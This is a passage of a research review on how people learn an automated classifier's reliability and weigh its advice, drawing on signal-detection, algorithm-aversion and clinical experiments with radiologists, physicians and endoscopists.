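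Neither kind of mistaken belief is necessarily the whole explanation. Bartlett and McCarley note that people also adjust their cutoffs too little when researchers change the base rate or the payoffs with no machine involved, so adjusting too little could be a general habit. However, McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with a classifier were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. This suggests that people can combine two opinions better than they do with a machine, although human partners are often about equally good, which makes it easier to know how much weight to give each.

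Participants may also have had too little reason to try. Most received a flat 10 Australian dollars for 45 minutes. In the third mineral experiment, Bartlett and McCarley added a score, with five points for each correct answer and minus five for each error. A participant who was right on 90 of the 100 samples with the classifier's help would score 400. Copying every label would score about 430, and using the graded evidence perfectly would score about 460. The points could not be exchanged for anything, and these differences in score may have been too small to notice. The classifier's benefit was 0.10 greater than in the first experiment, but the 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.47, so adding the score could have slightly reduced the benefit or nearly doubled it.

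Attention is even harder to rule out as an explanation. The label and its number disappeared before the sample appeared, so participants had to remember both while looking at the sample. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that many participants ignored the number to save effort.

People may also look less carefully once a classifier has labelled an item. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If that happened in the mineral task, the participants' own d′ was lower with the classifier than without it. The calculated ideal would then be too high, and some of the shortfall would come from looking less carefully rather than from weighting the label wrongly.

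One result from the factory task points to a cause other than misjudging the classifier. Strong students with a weak classifier kept exactly the right average distance between their cutoffs, yet their joint d′ was 2.1 instead of 2.3. Douer and Meyer set the students' d′ through the heights of the rectangles and did not test the students without the classifier. A student who misjudged a height, or whose cutoff drifted from one item to the next, would fall below 2.3 even if they used the classifier sensibly.

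## Experiments on learning how reliable a classifier is

In the mineral-sorting experiments, participants read that the classifier was right 93% of the time. Many operators have no such figure, or have one from tests under different conditions, so they have to judge the classifier's reliability by watching it succeed and fail.

### Counting successes and errors

An operator who is unsure of a classifier's accuracy can still follow Bayes' theorem by holding a probability distribution over the possible accuracies and updating it whenever they learn whether an output was right. The beta distribution is convenient because two numbers describe it. A Beta(9, 1) belief has a mean of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Each success adds one to the first number and each error adds one to the second, so seven successes and three errors turn it into Beta(16, 4), with a mean of 80%.

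The sum of the two numbers shows how firm the belief is. A Beta(90, 10) belief also has a mean of 90%, but the same ten cases lower it only to 88%. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether someone overreacted to a run of errors without knowing how firm that person's belief was beforehand. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark for an unknown classifier without assumptions about what the person believes it is like.

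An operator who is confident in the classifier should also react more to an error than to a success. Starting from a Beta(9, 1) belief, one error lowers the mean by 8.2 percentage points, while one success raises it by 0.9, so an operator who seems to dwell on errors may be updating correctly.

The counting rule assumes that accuracy never changes. If it can change, for instance because the weather affects a sensor, recent cases should count for more than old ones. The rule also assumes that the operator finds out about successes and errors alike.

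### Feedback on some cases only

A baggage screener who opens every bag the classifier flags soon learns what share of its alarms are true. If they never open the other bags, they see none of the classifier's misses.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, analyzes the effects of such one-sided feedback. Its decision-maker, such as a doctor ordering biopsies, has their own opinion on each case and a machine's recommendation, but does not know whether the machine is better or worse than they are. They check the machine, and revise their belief about it, only in cases where they decide to act.

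Suppose the better of two possible machines has the baggage classifier's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, and the worse one has rates of 80% and 10%. Each true alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, and each false alarm halves them. When 2% of bags hold a banned item, the better machine gives 490 false alarms for every 180 true ones. A screener who has the better machine but checks only the flagged bags therefore becomes more and more sure that it is the worse one. This screener does not count the thousands of clean bags that the machine did not flag, which are evidence in its favour. With these error rates, the screener's belief moves in the wrong direction on average whenever fewer than about 25% of bags hold a banned item.

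Once the screener's opinion of the machine falls low enough, they go back to searching the bags that look suspicious to them. Among those bags, they can check whether the machine was right when it raised no alarm as well as when it did, and the evidence now favours the machine. Their opinion of it recovers, they start following its alarms again, and their opinion starts to fall again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the base rate is below the critical value.

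When the condition is common, the decision-maker may make the opposite mistake and become certain that a worse machine is better. Most of the machine's alarms are then true, so the decision-maker may come to follow it every time and never see the cases it misses. In the example, this can happen at base rates above about 42%.

These proofs concern a hypothetical decision-maker and assume that people learn nothing from cases they do not check. A perfect Bayesian who knew the base rate could learn from the number of alarms alone, because the better machine would flag 6.7% of bags and the worse one 11.4%.

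### Tracking a reliability that changes

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a map with the help of automated advice. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be right. In most conditions, the advice's reliability changed without warning. For one group it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, and for another it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

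On average, the students' estimates followed the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The latest case also strongly affected their estimates, which rose after a success and fell after an error.

To find out how the students were learning, researchers fitted seven models of learning, and one model without any, to each student's answers. Several of the models build on the delta rule, in which people learn from prediction error, the gap between what happened and what they expected:

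new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error. Because the learning rate is constant, old cases gradually lose influence, whereas the beta model weights all cases equally.

The model that fitted best runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart, since a large gap suggests that the reliability has changed. For example, if the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.3, both estimates start at 90%, and the person switches at a gap of 30 points, one error lowers their answer to 86% and a second error in a row lowers it to 44%. Someone who started with a Beta(9, 1) belief would answer 82% and then 75%.

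This model ranked first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, the beta model fitted best for at most 9% in any condition. The model without learning fitted best for between 7% and 47% of these students, depending on the condition, and its share was highest where the reliability dipped only slightly.

Reacting strongly to the last few cases was sensible for students when the advice they received became more or less reliable. The two-speed model also fit best in the condition where reliability stayed at 75% throughout, so those students reacted to changes that were only chance, though they had no way of knowing that.

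### Estimates that do not move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or delegated to an AI system. The AI's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of grammar trials, 60% of travel trials and 90% of picture trials. After each trial, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had not delegated, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

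The researchers also measured how firm each belief was. Before each task, participants said how reliable they would consider the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and expects to go to 64% or 55% has roughly a Beta(6, 4) belief. Participants' actual updates went in the right direction but were only about half the size of the benchmark updates calculated from their own answers (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would match the benchmark).

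In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not move from one trial to the next. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, so the average of one half does not mean that everyone takes half-steps. Estimates were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the participant expected.

A slope near 1 does not show that people update correctly whenever they update. Someone who ignores two errors and makes up for all of them after the third would leave their estimate unchanged twice and then make one large change. Participants may also have left the slider where it was because their estimate had changed too little to be worth reporting. But those who never changed an estimate did worse, finishing each task 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21.1 points for the rest.

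Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose final estimate was 10 points higher in one task tended to start the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because the AI's accuracy in grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. But participants did not know that, and it seems reasonable to expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better than average at another.

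The estimates were related to delegation. With the other measure held constant, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher.

### False alarms

Operators can learn the predictive value of alarms directly, by noting what share of them turn out to be true. Someone who starts with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the baggage classifier's alarms, and then sees 100 alarms of which 27 are true, should end up expecting about 33% of alarms to be true. They should then respond less urgently than at the start. In the laboratory, Getty and colleagues found that participants did react more slowly to a warning when a smaller share of warnings was true.

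People also respond less often to less reliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Most of the others took an all-or-nothing approach.

Matching is a poor strategy for an operator with no other evidence. In the baggage example, a screener who searched a random 27% of the flagged bags would avoid 358 needless searches but let through 132 of the 180 banned items that the classifier had caught. As in guessing games, the screener would do better to treat every flagged bag the same way.

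However, someone whose response rate is close to the predictive value may not be matching. An ideal screener who also looks at the image would search about 20% of the flagged bags if misses and needless searches were equally bad, and 91% if a miss were 50 times as bad. Researchers have to look at which alarms people ignore to tell matching from good judgement.

### Algorithms that people have seen err

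The best-known claim about overreaction comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies with 2,367 participants, people forecast real outcomes and then chose whether a statistical model or a human, usually themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In three of the studies, they used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

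Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. The model was more accurate than people in every study. Its forecasts for the business students missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while people's missed by 27 to 29. In the airline passenger forecasts, the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

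In all four of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This held even for people who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 83% of them had watched the model do better. Among that 83%, the effect remained clear in three studies but could have been due to chance in the fourth.

Bayes' theorem justifies part of this reaction. Participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, so they may have expected its errors to be smaller than 23 percentiles. They knew much more about their own abilities than about the model's, so seeing their own errors should have changed their confidence less. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. In the same two groups, average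 confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 and 2.6, respectively.

The choice is harder to defend, because most people who had seen the model err chose the human even though they were about equally confident in both. Lower confidence therefore explains only part of the aversion. People seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would give up their own forecasts.

Later work suggests that people do not dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the result fits the earlier studies, in which people who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in the model than in the human.

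In meta-analyses, attitudes to AI vary with the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. In a second meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan describes, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Both average over many kinds of preference, so they provide little evidence about how people react to an error they have just seen.

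Some studies define "algorithm aversion" differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term for any failure to follow correct advice, whatever the reason. Members of the public failed to follow correct advice 45.1% of the time, and people at the US Military Academy 44.4%.

### Physicians and an AI that sorted patients wrongly

People can also keep following a classifier whose labels are uninformative. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, to treat a fictitious disease. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally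 well, or equally badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, and physicians who rated it higher did not follow its labels noticeably more.

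The physicians made the labels look right by giving the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. At those treatment rates, about 65% of these patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups. There would have been about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that physicians ignored what they saw.

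The second experiment is stronger. 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. This time they had enough evidence. An average physician saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, and a useless drug would hardly ever produce a 47-point gap in recovery rates between groups of that size. Vinas and colleagues did not ask these physicians to rate the AI.

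In both experiments, the rating for the highly sensitive group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality. They also found that physicians who gave the useless drug more often thought it worked better. They had earlier found similar results with members of the public, so medical training did not protect against the error.

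The set-up may have encouraged the physicians to trust the AI. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated it, and Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians probably assumed someone had. Doctors also learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

### Why some errors weigh heavily and others go unnoticed

The table compares the four sets of experiments that gave people evidence about an automated system.

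| | How people could see an error | What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Wrong advice beside the correct answer | Estimated reliability after each case | Estimates swung with the latest case |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Forecast beside the true result | One choice covering all later forecasts | Many people gave up the better forecaster |
| Biswas and colleagues | Wrong answer beside the correct one | Estimated reliability after each case | Two thirds of estimates did not move |
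| Vinas and colleagues | Only by comparing recovery rates across groups | Treatments and judged effectiveness | The labels kept their influence |

The most obvious difference is how easily people could see errors. A forecast that misses by 23 percentiles is plainly wrong once the result appears. The physicians couldn't tell from a single patient that a label was wrong, since some highly sensitive patients would fail to recover even if the AI were right. They also had to think about whether the drug worked, and nobody asked them about the AI until the end, whereas the students classifying ships had to consider the classifier's reliability after every case.

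The kind of output matters too. A numerical forecast is almost never exactly right, so people who watched the statistical model saw it miss nearly every time. The operator of a classifier that is right 90% of the time mostly sees correct answers.

The visibility of errors cannot fully explain the contrast with algorithm aversion, because Biswas and colleagues showed every error plainly and most estimates still did not change. Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers recorded, since the same person could look stubborn or fickle depending on the measure. When people must choose one forecaster for all later rounds, a small loss of confidence can reverse the choice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same loss appears as a small change in the estimate, or as no change if the person does not bother to move the slider.

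None of these experiments varied how visible errors were while keeping the task and the measure the same, so these explanations are conjectures. If visibility does matter, an operator's opinion of a classifier will depend on which of its errors they learn about. For example, a screener learns within minutes that an alarm was false but may never hear about a weapon the machine missed, so they could trust the machine too little when it raises an alarm and too much when it doesn't.

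## Experiments with radiologists and other clinicians

Clinicians have years of training and often have information about a patient that a classifier lacks, so they may have better reasons to overrule it than people who compare coloured squares and know only what is on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how well clinicians combine their own information with a classifier's output. They also use a weighted form of Bayes' theorem to define automation neglect and automation bias.

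### Chest X-rays with and without AI predictions

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues analyse readings by 227 professional radiologists, most of whom work for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed cases drawn from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. They used a slider to give the probability of each condition on a list, and recorded whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a patch in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which affects the heart and the area around it).

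The classifier, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw its predictions for 50 example patients and had to answer questions about it correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues ran three variants of an experiment with a two-by-two design. Radiologists always saw the X-ray, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

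| Variant | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, no patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Variant 1 rules out any memory of an earlier reading but, unlike variants 2 and 3, it cannot show how one radiologist's view of one patient changes. Memory seems to have mattered little in variant 2, because radiologists' later answers did not move towards the AI predictions they had seen in an earlier session.

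Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York assessed all 324 patients, using both the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AUC, a common measure of how well someone ranks cases, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own answers would have given 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained information that the AI's predictions did not.

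Without the AI's predictions, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the predictions reduced this gap by 18.3%, but the radiologists' average distance from the panel's verdict, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%, stayed at about 23 points. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced that distance by 4%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

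The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, seeing that prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the prediction was near the middle of the scale, it moved their assessments further away. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent.

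Agarwal and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out Bayesian updating with correct beliefs, under which seeing a prediction never makes decisions worse on average.

The argument needs care, because a correct probability can score worse than an incorrect one when error is measured as distance from a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a radiologist would report 10% alone, and the correct probability given the AI's prediction is 40%. Of 100 such patients, 40 have the condition. A report of 10% is on average 42 percentage points from the verdict, while the correct report of 40% is 48 points away. An ideal radiologist could therefore appear to do worse with the AI's prediction than without it when the AI is uncertain. Counting wrong decisions has a similar flaw, since someone who considers a miss worse than a false alarm should accept extra false alarms.

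The harm to confident radiologists is better evidence. If people's answers are well calibrated, more information should on average bring them closer to the verdict, whatever they first believed. These radiologists moved further away, and the pattern remained after Agarwal and colleagues corrected for poor calibration. In a simulation, a Bayesian with the same information as the radiologists improved across the whole range of AI predictions.

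### The weights behind the pattern

To estimate how radiologists updated their beliefs, Agarwal and colleagues used the 11,420 pairs of answers from variants 2 and 3 in which the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted the weighted equation under three assumptions about how radiologists handle overlap, and the J-statistic measures how badly each version fits. In the equation, b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own.

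| How radiologists treat the AI's evidence | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| As overlapping with their view of the same condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| As overlapping with their view of every condition | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version with independence fits far better than either alternative (p < 0.001). On these estimates, radiologists show both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

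Suppose a radiologist would report a probability of 10% alone, then sees a prediction that should add 2 to their log-odds if it is independent of their own information. Bayes' theorem would bring them to 45%, but with weights of 0.26 on the prediction and 0.88 on their own assessment, they reach only 20%.

Neglect of this kind wastes information but does not explain why uncertain predictions did harm. They did harm because radiologists failed to account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% is above the base rate, and a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate. But if the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow in the same image, a prediction of only 30% may be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%,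 the radiologists' average reported probability rose, although it should have fallen according to the Bayesian benchmark.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the unaided readings into three groups, based on how the correct update compared with the one a person would make by assuming independence. The table shows how much the AI's help changed the distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

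| Update that assumes independence | Share of readings | Radiologists | Fitted model | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −8.5 |

The gain in the top row and the losses in the other two almost cancel out, so the average hardly moved. The fitted model correctly predicts the direction of the change in every row but badly underestimates its size. A model with automation neglect alone predicts improvement in every row, so it gets the direction wrong in the two rows with losses.

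Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and AI assistance helped most in these cases. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed finding.

### How firm the estimates are

Agarwal and colleagues cannot observe what a radiologist noticed in an image, so they use the probability that the radiologist reported without the AI as a stand-in. They assume that, among cases with the same reported probability and the same true condition, what the radiologist noticed is unrelated to what the AI detected. This assumption would fail if, for example, two radiologists reported the same probability, one because of a shadow that the AI also detected and the other because of something it missed. The estimates of the correct update, and therefore the evidence for signal dependence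 neglect, depend on this assumption.

Much of the apparent neglect of the AI may come from how radiologists use a probability scale. The probabilities they reported averaged 23%, but the panel found a condition in only 15% of cases. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced each reported probability with how often the panel found the condition after such reports, the gap between the weights almost disappeared (b became 0.60 and d 0.64). The version that assumes independence still fitted best, although its J-statistic was now 93. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister these tests.

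The AI's superiority also depends on which panel sets the standard. Against the consensus of the participating radiologists, the AI beats only 43% of them if that consensus comes from readings with clinical history, and 48% if it comes from readings of the X-ray alone. The finding that assistance brought little or no average benefit depends less on the standard. For readings without a clinical history, the effect of assistance ranged from moving them 0.6 points closer to the standard to moving them 1.9 points further away, depending on how Agarwal and colleagues defined it.

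### Dividing the work between radiologist and AI

If a radiologist with the AI is sometimes worse than either alone, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and inferred from the follow-up decisions that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss.

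An ideal radiologist would never need to work without the AI's prediction. The only reason to leave them out of a case would be to save their time, and even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone. When misses are costly enough, the actual radiologists take part in 51% of cases, but they work without the AI in most of those.

When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. The most accurate approach therefore divides cases between the AI and radiologists. Compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, this makes fewer serious errors and saves $4.90 of the radiologist's time per patient.

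Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for such a separation of roles in an editorial published and summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The calculation is not yet a plan for a hospital, because it treats one condition at a time, while a real X-ray needs checking for all of them. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew that the AI had already handled the easy cases.

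### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used the experiment's public data to examine whether radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI. He measured this calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and their share of correct answers when working without the AI.

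Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI (p = 0.026). Less accurate radiologists also gained more, by 0.69 points per standard deviation of accuracy. At equal accuracy, differences in calibration come entirely from differences in confidence, so the first result is about confidence. This pattern makes sense if overconfident people reject advice that they need.

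The evidence is modest. Calibration alone was not a significant predictor (p = 0.96), and the association was no longer significant with another common measure of calibration, or when variant 1 or variant 2 was analyzed separately. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and he co-authored the earlier study whose findings it supports.

Martin also found that the AI slightly raised radiologists' average share of correct answers, from 90.1% to 90.6%. This does not contradict Agarwal and colleagues, because Martin counts yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, while their main results concern probabilities for two. Most of the 15 are rare, and judging by how often the panel found them, someone who always answered "absent" would be right about 94% of the time.

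### The same accuracy under two names

The X-ray experiment cannot show whether radiologists would have treated an equally accurate non-AI source differently. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) made that comparison with 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics.

Each physician read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. For some physicians, chosen at random, the result came from a dipstick, the routine urine test. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records. Both had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative one a ratio of 1/3.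 By Bayes' rule, a physician who started at 50% would move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result. The change after an AI result was 7.6 points, or 41%, smaller. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Physicians who barely responded to the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing habits were similar to those of other physicians.

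Physicians who did use the AI responded about correctly to positive results but too little to negative ones, as if both were equally informative. With the dipstick, they took into account that a negative result is more informative than a positive one. They had presumably learned this from training and practice, but did not work out the same thing about the AI from its error rates. As a result, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

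Later in the survey, the physicians saw both results together. Those told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick largely redundant, updated almost as much as those told that the two were independent. This is cleaner evidence of signal dependence neglect than the radiologists' data, because the researchers stated the overlap and did not have to estimate it.

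Huang and colleagues hold that an ideal physician would respond identically to both sources because their error rates are the same. That is true only if the two sources overlap equally with what the physician already knows. The AI tool used past diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which also appeared in the patient descriptions, so physicians would be right to discount its result a little. But a small overlap would not justify ignoring the result. Physicians who overlooked an overlap they had just read about are also unlikely to have allowed for one that nobody mentioned.

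### Endoscopists who used the AI well

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of bowel growths and asked whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists saw the clips again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Laboratory examination of the tissue established the correct diagnosis.

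With AI help, endoscopists' diagnostic accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while incorrect advice reduced them by a factor of 1.85. Less experienced endoscopists gained more than experts.

The endoscopists also adjusted their reliance on the AI from case to case. The AI's diagnosis could change from one frame of the video to the next, and they took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. When they had initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if they rated its confidence very high, but only 28% if they rated it very low. Their own initial confidence had a smaller effect. They switched 60% of the time when it was very high and 70% when it was very low. Both kinds of confidence predicted accuracy well.

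Reverberi and colleagues call this behaviour "Bayesian-like", and the adjustments go in the right direction. But they did not calculate how large the adjustments should have been, so the endoscopists may still have given the AI too much or too little weight. The endoscopists also rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they gave their final diagnosis, so some may have rated it lower because they had just rejected the AI's advice. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from practice, since the session with the AI always came second.

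Endoscopists using the AI were right 80.2% of the time. Whether they were more accurate than the AI alone depends on how one scores its unclear outputs. The AI's accuracy was 84.9% if one excludes the clips on which endoscopists found its output unclear, and 72.9% if those clips count as errors. When a program interpreted the output instead, and unclear cases again counted as errors, the AI's accuracy was 79.3%.

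It is unclear why the endoscopists gained when the radiologists did not. The radiologists also saw the AI's confidence in each case, expressed as a probability, but they may have found a number harder to use than a flickering label. The difference may also be partly due to how performance was measured, because the endoscopists only had to choose a diagnosis, and an error in a probability often doesn't change that choice.

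### Studies that plant errors

In other experiments, clinicians seem to have followed AI far too readily. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a study of 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

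These numbers, though alarming, do not show that the radiologists gave the suggestions too much weight. If the 79.7% applies to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of those 40 mammograms, whereas copying every suggestion would have made them right on 70%. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not include readings without the AI, so it cannot show whether the radiologists would have done better alone.

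Some studies define automation bias so broadly that even an ideal operator shows it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study of breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

A calculation with the two-cutoff model illustrates this. Suppose the condition is present in half of all cases, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and the operator has a d′ of 1.5 and makes errors independent of the classifier's. The table shows how often different operators are right. The last column shows the results when the classifier's error rate has risen to 30% without the operator's knowledge.

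| Operator | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All cases, 10% errors | All cases, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Gives it half the correct weight | 93% | 51% | 89% | 80% |
| Gives it the correct weight | 99% | 24% | 91% | 76% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 90% | 70% |

On the cases that the classifier gets wrong, an ideal operator's accuracy falls from 77% without the classifier to 24% with it. The drop is similar to the one in the mammography study, but here the same reliance on the classifier makes the operator right on nearly all other cases. An operator who gives the classifier too little weight also does worse on its errors than they would alone. A researcher who looked only at those errors would therefore conclude that both operators rely on it too much, and would even rate the ideal operator below the other. Over all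 cases at the usual error rate, the ideal operator is more accurate.

Findings of overreliance and underweighting can therefore describe the same behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues used the errors that a real classifier made and estimated weights from all its predictions. Dratsch and colleagues first made their suggestions look reliable and then made 30% of them wrong. As the last column shows, an operator who had correctly learned to expect 10% errors would then do slightly worse than without the classifier. Vinas and colleagues put physicians in a similar position by giving them worthless labels, since the physicians probably assumed that someone had validated the AI.

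Experience should also reduce the harm from wrong advice, even among ideal operators. With a d′ of 3 instead of 1.5, the ideal operator in the table would be right on 78% of the classifier's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when reading without the marks, but only 23% when reading with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 ratings.

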